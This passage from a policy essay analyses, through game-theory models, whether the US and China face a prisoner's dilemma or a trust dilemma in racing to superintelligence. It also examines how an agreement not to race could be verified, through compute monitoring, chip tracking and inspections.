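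Rendall and colleagues worry more that China will respond by racing. Even if China is not racing now, it may feel it has to if Americans keep insisting that the two countries are in a race. They want the United States to avoid provoking a race and to put more effort into AI safety, both on its own and with China.

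## Whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

China and the United States face a trust dilemma if each would race to superintelligence only for fear that the other will. Both could then stop as soon as each believed the other had stopped. They face a prisoner's dilemma if each would race even against a rival that held back, in which case reassurance would achieve nothing. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma. They need this claim, because in a prisoner's dilemma both states may want restraint and still have no good reason to practise it.

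### The two games

In both games, two states choose at the same time whether to race or hold back. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it in *Against racing to AGI* to express the advocates' view. Their scores are below, with the American score first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
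| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States scores 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So racing is better whatever China does, and China can reason the same way. Both race and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back doesn't solve the problem, because a state gains by cheating even if it trusts its rival completely. The states would need something that changed the scores, such as a large penalty for racing.

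With a score of 2.5 instead of 4 for racing alone, the United States prefers to hold back if China does (3 against 2.5) and to race if China races (2 against 0). This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare. Both states holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, because neither state gains by changing its choice alone. To reach the better outcome, each state needs enough evidence that the other will hold back, but penalties aren't necessary.

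The two games differ in whether a state would want to race if it were certain its rival would not. Katzke and Futerman think it would not want to, because a state that raced alone would still risk war, loss of control and the collapse of its own political system. They add that even a mild preference for mutual restraint is enough to make the situation a trust dilemma. The final scores in *Against racing to AGI*, which include the benefits of cooperation, also fit a trust dilemma.

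Some models produce a prisoner's dilemma by leaving these dangers out. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability times a "rivalry coefficient". With a coefficient of 2 and a capability of 10 on each side, both states score −10. If both slow down to 8 for safety, both score −8. But a state that returns to 10 alone scores −6 and leaves its rival with −12, so both return to 10. The formula has no term for catastrophe because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misalignment as a future one. A government that took loss of control seriously would score the outcomes differently. If the coefficient is below 1, the formula makes both states better off when both race, and the only reason to slow down is the safety that the formula omits.

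### From the risk of ruin to a choice of game

In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States faces a 10 percent risk of losing control if it builds ASI and a 20 percent risk of disaster if it leaves ASI to China. If attack and loss of control are independent, building becomes the riskier choice once the chance of a ruinous attack exceeds about 11 percent. For example, if the chance of attack is 15 percent, the United States has a 76.5 percent chance (0.9 × 0.85) of avoiding both dangers. Its total risk from building is then 23.5 percent, compared with 20 percent from holding back, so holding back is safer.

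This calculation does not show which game the states are in, because it treats the 20 percent risk of holding back as fixed, when that risk depends on what China does. Suppose the United States sees a 25 percent chance that China will race, and an 80 percent chance that an unmatched Chinese project would end in disaster for Americans. Multiplying these gives the 20 percent. If the United States became certain that China would hold back, the risk of holding back would fall to zero, while building ASI would still carry a 10 percent risk of losing control. A government that cared only about survival would then hold back. If it became certain that China would race, holding back would carry an 80 percent risk, so it would build. This would be a trust dilemma even without any danger of war.

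The danger of war reduces how much trust the United States needs. If the only risk of building ASI is a 10 percent chance of losing control, the United States should hold back only if it is at least 87.5 percent confident that China will too. If the danger of war raises the total risk to 23.5 percent, it needs to be only about 71 percent confident.

This example is a trust dilemma because it assumes that a state wants nothing from ASI except security. A government that wanted lasting military superiority, as Amodei did for the democracies in 2024, might accept a 10 percent risk to get it, even if its rival had given up on ASI. It would then be in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that wanted only security could also be in one if it doubted that restraint would last. If it expected China to keep an agreement for five years but saw a 30 percent chance of a successful secret project after that,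 mutual restraint would be more dangerous than building ASI at a risk of 23.5 percent.

### How much trust a state needs

The same reasoning works for any set of scores. Let *R* be a state's score when both hold back, *T* its score when it races alone, *P* its score when both race, and *S* its score when it holds back alone. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, it can expect *qR* + (1 − *q*)*S* from holding back and *qT* + (1 − *q*)*P* from racing. The two are equal when

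*q* = (*P* − *S*) / ((*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)).

The state loses *P* − *S* if it holds back while its rival races, and *R* − *T* if it races against a rival that would have held back. In a trust dilemma both losses are positive, and the state should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above *q*.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with these scores:

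| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| Defect | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The table matches the trust dilemma described in the text only if the column player's score comes first. A state then scores 10 when both cooperate, 2 when it defects alone, 1 when both defect and 0 when it cooperates alone, so it does better to defect against a rival that defects. The usual convention puts the row player's score first. Under that convention the game is not a trust dilemma, because a state should cooperate whatever its rival does. It scores 10 instead of 0 by cooperating if its rival cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival defects.

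With those scores, *q* is 1 / (1 + 8), or one ninth. (It is close to the break-even chance of attack only by coincidence.) So a state should hold back even if it is 85 percent sure that its rival is racing. This would make an agreement on ASI very easy to keep, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect".

The low figure depends on a score that is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. In the table, holding back while a rival builds ASI is only one point worse than an all-out race. But they also say that for a defensive realist state, the worst case is being at the total mercy of an adversary. If being left behind is scored −100 instead of 0, *q* becomes 101 / (101 + 8), or about 93 percent. The state should then race if it sees even a 10 percent chance that its rival won't hold back.

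Katzke and Futerman write that the necessary trust falls as the gap between the scores for mutual cooperation and mutual defection widens. That is true if the scores for the other two outcomes stay the same. But the gap is 9 points in both versions of the table, while the necessary trust is 11 percent in one and 93 percent in the other.

They could reply that a race would be almost as bad as being left behind. If the payoff is −95 when both states race and −100 for a state that is left behind, the necessary trust drops to 5 / (5 + 8), or about 38 percent. The result depends on how much a state improves its chances by racing against a rival that is already racing. Someone who expects a race to end in war or loss of control will say that the state gains very little by racing, while someone who thinks the United States would probably win safely will say that it gains almost everything.

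Governments may lean towards the second view whatever the evidence. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who thought this way about AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In the formula, they would score being left behind below almost any outcome of a race, and they would need near certainty before holding back.

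Katzke and Futerman also suggest that two states might establish trust simply by showing each other that they are rational. But racing is also rational for a state that expects its rival to race, so each state must believe that the other expects restraint. If each needs to be 93 percent confident of the other's restraint before holding back, the United States might trust China's intentions and still race because it thought China had some doubts about the United States. If each needs only 11 percent confidence, only extraordinary suspicion would start a race.

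### RAND's model of the two games

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a model that can produce either game, despite its title. Each of two countries develops AGI at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. A country can then expect:

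| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps to the baseline | (*A* + *B*)/2 | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| It accelerates | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* |

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is worth more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is worth less, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the structure of a trust dilemma.

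In an invented example, coming first is worth 110, coming second is worth 10, and a country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a 20 percent chance of coming first. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 30 percentage points, which is worth 0.3 × 100, or 30, before the shared cost. If both keep to the baseline, each has an even chance and scores 60. If the shared cost is 20, a country that accelerates alone scores 70, so it accelerates. If the cost is 40, it scores only 50, and mutual restraint is stable.

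With the model's payoffs, the trust a country needs in order to hold back equals the value of accelerating divided by the shared cost. If the shared cost is 40, a country needs to be 75 percent confident in its rival, and if it is 300, only 10 percent. Restraint therefore requires less trust when the shared catastrophe would be worse. This supports Katzke and Futerman, but only for countries that agree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same costs and benefits, and they say a later model should include different perceptions.

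In practice, governments choose their pace many times before anyone builds AGI. If the two countries played a prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, both would accelerate in the last round because neither would have a future to protect. Knowing this, they would also accelerate in the round before, and so on back to the start. But nobody knows when AGI will arrive. In the longer version of the model, AGI has a fixed chance of appearing in each round, and until it does, the countries earn returns from their existing AI.

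If the countries pick one pace and stay with it, these returns can make cooperation stable. With a shared cost of 20, accelerating alone has a net advantage of 10 when AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent a round, cooperation is stable as long as the baseline pace earns about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. That condition seems doubtful, since companies that release better models sooner usually attract more customers and investment. If accelerating yields more before AGI arrives, a long wait makes cooperation harder.

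Cooperation is easier if countries can react to each other. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger", under which both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. A country that cheats gains only one round's head start. If interim returns are the same at either pace and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, the shared cost needs to exceed only 3 to keep both countries at the baseline, compared with 30 in the single-round game. But when the chance of arrival is 70 percent, it has to exceed 21, so a cost of 20 is no longer enough. An agreement that was stable for years might therefore break down once both governments thought AGI was close. The threat of retaliation also works only if countries can detect cheating within a round.

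### Slowing down and stopping

In the RAND model, one country always builds AGI, even if both cooperate. Two cautious countries would therefore still compete, each with a 50 percent chance of coming second. Katzke and Futerman instead use "cooperation" to mean that neither state builds ASI.

The difference is important for a state that regards second place as ruinous. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses does so to make its work as safe as possible, and one of the two still wins in the end. A safe win is worth 1 and uncontrolled ASI is worth −*C*. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure what it takes to build ASI, their formulas give three ranges:

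- If *C* is below about 1.6, both race.
- From about 1.6 to 8.9, the states are in a trust dilemma.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, because a careful state still has some chance of winning and preventing the catastrophe.

Katzke and Futerman's defensive state counts loss of control and a rival's dominance as equally bad, so its *C* is 0 and it faces a prisoner's dilemma. If both states paused, they would avoid an accident, but each would still have an even chance of being dominated by the other. A joint slowdown of the kind Amodei now recommends might therefore leave a fearful government with a reason to cheat, while an agreement not to build ASI would not. Sharing the benefits would lower the *C* at which the trust dilemma starts. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of winning, it would start at about 0.8 instead of 1.6.

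States with unequal capabilities may face neither dilemma. If one state would have an 88 percent chance of winning at equal speed, it pauses while its rival races when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader has room to be careful, while the laggard's only hope is to cut corners. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". It resembles the American fear that China would use any pause to catch up. More American trust in China would not solve the problem, because China would still race unless it thought the danger greater or the prize smaller.

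### Tan's model of a race already under way

Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised May 2026) that even an enormous shared danger will not restrain the competitors. Tan uses "preemption" to mean deploying AGI before a rival does, not attacking the rival's project.

The leader in Tan's model is the state that deploys first. It pays an investment cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and the leader wins a prize *V*. Otherwise both states suffer a catastrophe of size *D*. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

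leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

A state expects the same loss from catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so that loss cancels out when it compares the two. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". Suppose the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the prize is worth 100, a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 and the investment costs 8. The leader can expect −128 and the follower −200. Both expect to lose, but leading is better by 72. If a catastrophe means a loss of 3,000, the leader expects −528 and the follower −600, and the difference is still 72.

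With the original numbers, a state prefers leading to following once the prize is worth more than 10, but it can expect a positive result only if the prize is worth more than 260. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where rational states deploy a system that they expect to leave them worse off. Increasing the loss from a catastrophe to 3,000 extends the region to 760 but doesn't make any state more cautious.

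Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides against a nuclear first strike can expect to survive if its rival also holds back, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In the race Tan describes, a state that waits still suffers the catastrophe if its rival's system goes wrong.

This seems to contradict the RAND result, in which a larger shared cost helps cooperation. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, while Tan's own model assumes that the rival accelerates. The RAND table contains the same cancellation. If the rival accelerates, a country incurs *c* whether or not it accelerates too, so *c* cannot affect its choice. The cost matters only if the rival keeps to the baseline, because then the country can avoid it. The two papers differ mainly in whether they allow for the rival holding back, and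 less in their mathematics.

One can test this by adding an outcome that Tan leaves out, in which neither state ever deploys and both score 0. With a prize of 100, each state would rather have that outcome than lead and expect −128. But each would rather compete for first place if its rival will deploy, which makes this a trust dilemma. If competing means an even chance of leading or following, holding back is the better choice once a state is 22 percent confident that its rival will do the same. If the loss from catastrophe is 3,000, about 6 percent is enough. A greater danger therefore makes restraint easier, as long as restraint is possible at all.

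The whole suicide region is a trust dilemma in this sense, because it consists of the cases where leading is better than following but worse than nobody deploying. With the catastrophe set at 1,000, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when the prize is worth more than 260. Tan's result therefore describes well what happens after trust is gone, but it isn't evidence that states could never have trusted each other or that they could not stop a race they had begun.

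The same point weakens Tan's prediction that "warning shots", AI disasters that fall short of destroying civilisation, will change little unless they lead to new rules. Tan's reason is that a higher estimate of the catastrophe cancels out, but a disaster that frightened both governments might also persuade each that the other was ready to stop.

The cancellation also assumes that the danger is the same whoever deploys. Tan finds that a state has an extra reason to go first if it believes its own system would be safer than its rival's, and that this reason grows with the size of the catastrophe. If the American system had an 80 percent chance of being safe and the Chinese one 70 percent, and a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 points, the extra reason would be worth 100 points. Each government could believe its own system was the safer one, and each would then rush to protect the world from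 the other. A state that thought its rival more careful would instead have a reason to wait, though Tan says less about this case.

Tan proposes to change the payoffs, either by making the leader liable for an unsafe deployment or by sharing the prize. Liability would have to be twice the harm the catastrophe would do to each state, which Tan admits nobody could pay, and no authority could collect it from a superpower. Sharing looks more practical, but in the example with a catastrophe of 1,000, the follower would need about 49 percent of the prize for the states to wait as long as is best for them jointly. The follower would also have to trust a state with a decisive advantage to hand over that share, which is the weakness of Aschenbrenner's offer to China.

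Which model fits the present depends on whether the race has started. Tan assumes that the United States and China are already accelerating towards AGI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the two countries are racing yet. If they are right, each government can still reasonably hope that the other will hold back.

### Whose interests count

All these models treat a state as a single person with one set of preferences. When Katzke and Futerman's paper appeared, an online commenter objected that it moves between the interests of citizens and the interests of the state. Mutual restraint may be best for the citizens of both countries, the commenter argued, while racing alone is best for a state as an actor in its own right.

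The objection is weak for two of the three dangers, because a ruinous war or an uncontrolled ASI would destroy the state along with its citizens. Katzke and Futerman deliberately argue from the survival of the state, not the interests of humanity. But the objection does apply to the third danger, the loss of democracy. The American state could survive that, so a purely defensive state would have no reason to want restraint on that account, even though its voters would have an excellent one.

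The people who decide may also weigh the outcomes differently from the state and the voters. A president who expected to command the finished system might count the concentration of power as a benefit. In Katzke and Futerman's table, raising the score for racing alone from 2 to 11 is enough to turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary electoral motives could have a similar effect. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president's party has to win an election every four years, so a policy that serves the country in the long run may lose to one that serves the party now. Voters would quickly notice if China seemed to be pulling ahead, but they would not see a catastrophe that a president had avoided by holding back.

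Another reader thought that commercial pressure at home could turn a trust dilemma between governments into a prisoner's dilemma. Companies can gain from speed while the public bears most of the risk. But a company can't keep racing if its government enforces a limit, so this pressure matters mainly through its influence on officials. It would matter most in the United States, where the companies that would have to stop are also among the most vocal about whether China will stop too.

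## Whether an agreement not to race could be checked

Many advocates of racing agree that mutual restraint would be better than a race, but doubt that anyone could check whether China was keeping an agreement. Katzke and Futerman reply that the checks could be far from perfect and still be enough. But a government that thinks being left behind would be a disaster needs to be nearly certain that its rival is complying, so the quality of the checks matters a great deal.

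### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, although they could often reach the same balance of power for less money by doing so. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why these agreements are rare, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors go anywhere. But inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack it.

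Inspections have to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France refused to rely on German promises without them. The great powers did manage to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

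In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state keeps an agreement if

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*))*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*,

leaving out the discount for future gains. Here *λ* is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitors catch an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is what the state loses if the agreement ends, *G* is its gain from success and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 10, *k* is 1, *G* is 50 and *λ* is 10 percent. Monitors then need to catch a third of secret efforts. If success would be worth 100 instead of 50, they need to catch 89 percent.

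This seems to weaken Katzke and Futerman's case. An ASI that arrived suddenly and gave its owner a decisive advantage would make cheating quick and immensely valuable, so the monitoring would have to be very close. They could answer that ASI, unlike most weapons, endangers the state that builds it. If a successful project had a 10 percent chance of escaping control, with a loss of 500 if it did, the expected gain would fall from 100 to 40, and monitors would need to catch only 22 percent of secret efforts. But a government that trusted its engineers would leave that risk out of its calculation. Loose monitoring is therefore enough only if each government fears its own ASI as well as its rival's, and knows that the other does too.

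The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would be possible however tempting it was to cheat, because the two sides could monitor each other as closely as they liked. The prospects for an agreement on AI therefore depend heavily on how many other secrets inspectors would learn.

### Telling a superintelligence project from ordinary AI

Katzke and Futerman take their answer from a theory that the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published in 2023. The theory describes a technology by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and when it is low, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and when it is high, close inspection reveals more.

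By the 1970s, long-range missiles sat in buried silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads, so the two were easy to tell apart. Neither had many other uses, so the superpowers could limit missiles without much intrusion. Civilian nuclear plants are hard to tell from military ones, but they are separate from the rest of industry, and states let inspectors in. Cyber weapons are hard to tell from civilian technology and are also hard to separate from the rest of industry, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" for arms control.

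Katzke and Futerman agree that AI in general belongs in the dead zone. They argue that an ASI project does not, because it would need the largest data centres, and no army or economy can depend on a system that nobody has built. They suggest that states could protect their secrets by keeping the computers that train ASI away from those that run military AI.

In 2026, however, there is no separate ASI project to inspect. Private companies train the leading models and sell access to millions of customers, and if ASI comes soon, it may well be one of these companies' next product. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that these companies can change global security faster than governments can write rules. From the outside, a training run for ASI might look the same as one for a better programming assistant.

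If a treaty limited the size of training runs, nobody would have to judge a developer's purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The ban would make forbidden work easy to recognise, but it would also cover a good deal of ordinary work. DeepSeek-R1, a commercial model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could go on using existing models, but Scher and colleagues accept that industry would bear heavy costs and that the United States would give up its technological lead.

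A harder problem is that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. Someone who measured the cluster's activity to check a training limit could also learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. So the buildings where a company would train ASI are already part of the economy, even though ASI itself is not yet. Separating military work from large-scale training, as Katzke and Futerman suggest, would protect some of these secrets, but not the commercial ones.

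Vaynman and Volpe applied their theory to AGI in their 2025 chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and were much more pessimistic. They think an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail, because its inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. That access might let them learn about almost everything, whereas inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft.

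Pessimism about verification applies less to a ban on large training runs than to limits on military AI. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, American inspectors in the Cold War could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with an identical first stage. No comparable instrument shows what an AI model will do. A training ban doesn't need one, because inspectors can count chips and buildings and measure electricity use.

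Instead of a treaty, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisable. Members might give military systems digital watermarks, special chips or reasoning that auditors can follow. Companies would join to win government contracts or to avoid losing markets, as American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion threatened to cost them $600 million a year. But the cartel would manage military competition in AI without stopping it. Vaynman and Volpe say in a footnote that it could work only if the first country to reach AGI gained no massive advantage, so it could not work in the case that Katzke and Futerman are writing about.

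Daley sees a similar limit to a more modest agreement that would only require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. A leader who expected a lasting and decisive advantage would have no reason to join. Katzke and Futerman would answer that such a leader should still fear an attack or a loss of control, so the disagreement depends on how seriously governments take those dangers.

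### What each check would miss

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals and divides the checks into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. It covers only whether these checks are technically possible, not whether governments or companies would tolerate them.

Known chips are the easiest to control. Inspectors could work inside data centres, backed by tamper-proof cameras and meters on power and network traffic. Some chips could record their own use, and inspectors could rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gave the same result. If doubts remained, they could have the power cut off. These measures could show that a declared site was obeying the rules, but they would reveal nothing about undeclared sites. Older chips often lack the necessary security features, and it is uncertain whether outside meters could always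 make up for that.

New chips are also fairly easy to follow, because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could run a secret factory for leading AI chips today. But tracking new production would miss the millions of chips already in use, and thieves could still take small numbers in transit.

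Hidden chips are the weak point in checking such an agreement. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, largely by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Scher and colleagues propose banning groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so an unmonitored site could be hundreds of times over that limit and satellites might still miss it.

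A hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips could do a lot of damage to an agreement. Each chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. At 40 percent of that speed, the site would reach the banned total of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, while 16 chips would need about five years. A training run a hundred times larger would take the site more than nine months, giving spies and informers much longer to find it.

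Sales records and other documents can fill part of the gap. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only 15 percent, but it was looking for large sites and relied mainly on public information. Governments could also use building permits, electricity data and spies, but they would still start with hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, whose owners nobody has identified.

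Whistleblowers and interviews with researchers could expose activities that satellites cannot detect, such as secret work on algorithms. But a small site has few employees who might talk, and an engineer in China would probably risk much more by talking than one in California.

Better algorithms would weaken all of these checks, so Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could search the code for training runs on monitored clusters for new methods, and examine the training data for forbidden improvements. A cheater could avoid both checks by developing a method in a small secret data centre and using it there. A company can also make an existing model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers, and limits on training would not prevent this.

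Governments could lower the permitted amount of computation as algorithms improved, but each cut would mean looking for smaller illegal sites, which are harder to find. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build ASI on widely available hardware. If better algorithms caused much of the recent acceleration at OpenAI and Anthropic, this may happen sooner than seemed likely in 2024. These checks could plausibly support an agreement for some years, but not indefinitely.

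Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long an agreement to pause might last. The world's computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other side has less time to respond. In one example, the two countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months. Safety research that both sides match and verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. Katzke and Futerman instead expect trust to grow as each state sees the other keep the treaty. Both effects could be real. A treaty that also capped chip production, as some proposals would, should make the response time in Gan's model shrink more slowly.

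### How much doubt is acceptable

Even good checks leave some doubt, and governments have to decide how much they can accept. In the early 1960s, seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that each number was a political judgment about the remaining risk, not a scientific one. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

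Daley fears that efforts to verify an AI agreement could undermine themselves. A state that worries about spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then demand closer inspection, which makes the first state worry more about spying. Better technology may not help, because AI that is good at spotting a forbidden training run is also good at working out a laboratory's plans from its electricity use and chip failures. A state would also have to consider what future AI might learn from the same records.

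Katzke and Futerman think states would tolerate more leakage of information than usual because an agreement on ASI would be so valuable to them. This is reasonable for commercial secrets but less convincing for information that would help a rival attack data centres, since fear of such an attack is one of the main reasons to want an agreement.

### Whether fear would be enforcement enough

If inspectors found a secret project, someone would have to respond, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty would need strong penalties. They argue that once leaders understood how dangerous a race was, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

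Others want the agreement to include the threat of force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. Scher and colleagues would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt a project only if these failed.

Fear of conflict deters a cheater only if the cheater thinks that somebody might fight, so Katzke and Futerman also rely on the threat of force, but they leave it unwritten. The advantage is that no government would be bound to start a war over ambiguous satellite pictures. However, a cheater could more easily gamble that nobody would respond with force, and the history of preventive attacks suggests that a nuclear power would be more likely to face sabotage than bombing.

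A more believable penalty between the United States and China is the grim trigger from RAND's model, in which the side that was cheated starts racing too. This wouldn't require anyone to attack a nuclear power, but the violation would have to be discovered early. Daley points out that inspectors who discover a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied are too late to warn anyone. Katzke and Futerman's light enforcement therefore needs fast detection, which small hidden sites would be the most likely to escape because they are the hardest to find.

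Other countries are a separate problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. The two powers' fear of each other would not deter a third country that thought it could win. But they could put much more pressure on most such countries than on each other, through sanctions, control of chip supplies and, as a last resort, sabotage.

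### What governments wanted in late 2026

Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology, and so far they have been right. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The prime minister's office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, but this is not a proposal to ban ASI.

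Three weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

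President Trump still refuses to slow down or to go much beyond a hotline with Beijing. China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for an AI system's whole life. This plan is for Chinese companies and includes no offer to stop racing.

Some American strategists think an agreement would be harmful even if both governments wanted one. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take this view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which published their article, argues in another paper that AI is a general-purpose technology, unsuited to treaties that count and cap weapons. It adds that China is behind in models and chips and would gain if everyone else slowed down while China sped up.

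The first objection is a good objection to arms control for all AI, which Katzke and Futerman also think infeasible. The second assumes that China would not slow down, but the checks are meant to find out whether it does. Gan's model also gives a reason to think that a verified pause would favour China less than the institute fears. A follower advances partly by copying the leader, and has less to copy as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests.

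Governments could begin testing the checks before they agree on a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. Daley proposes a similar effort for AI, in much shorter cycles. Chip makers, laboratories, cloud companies and security agencies would test what each method can detect, how quickly, and what sensitive information it reveals.
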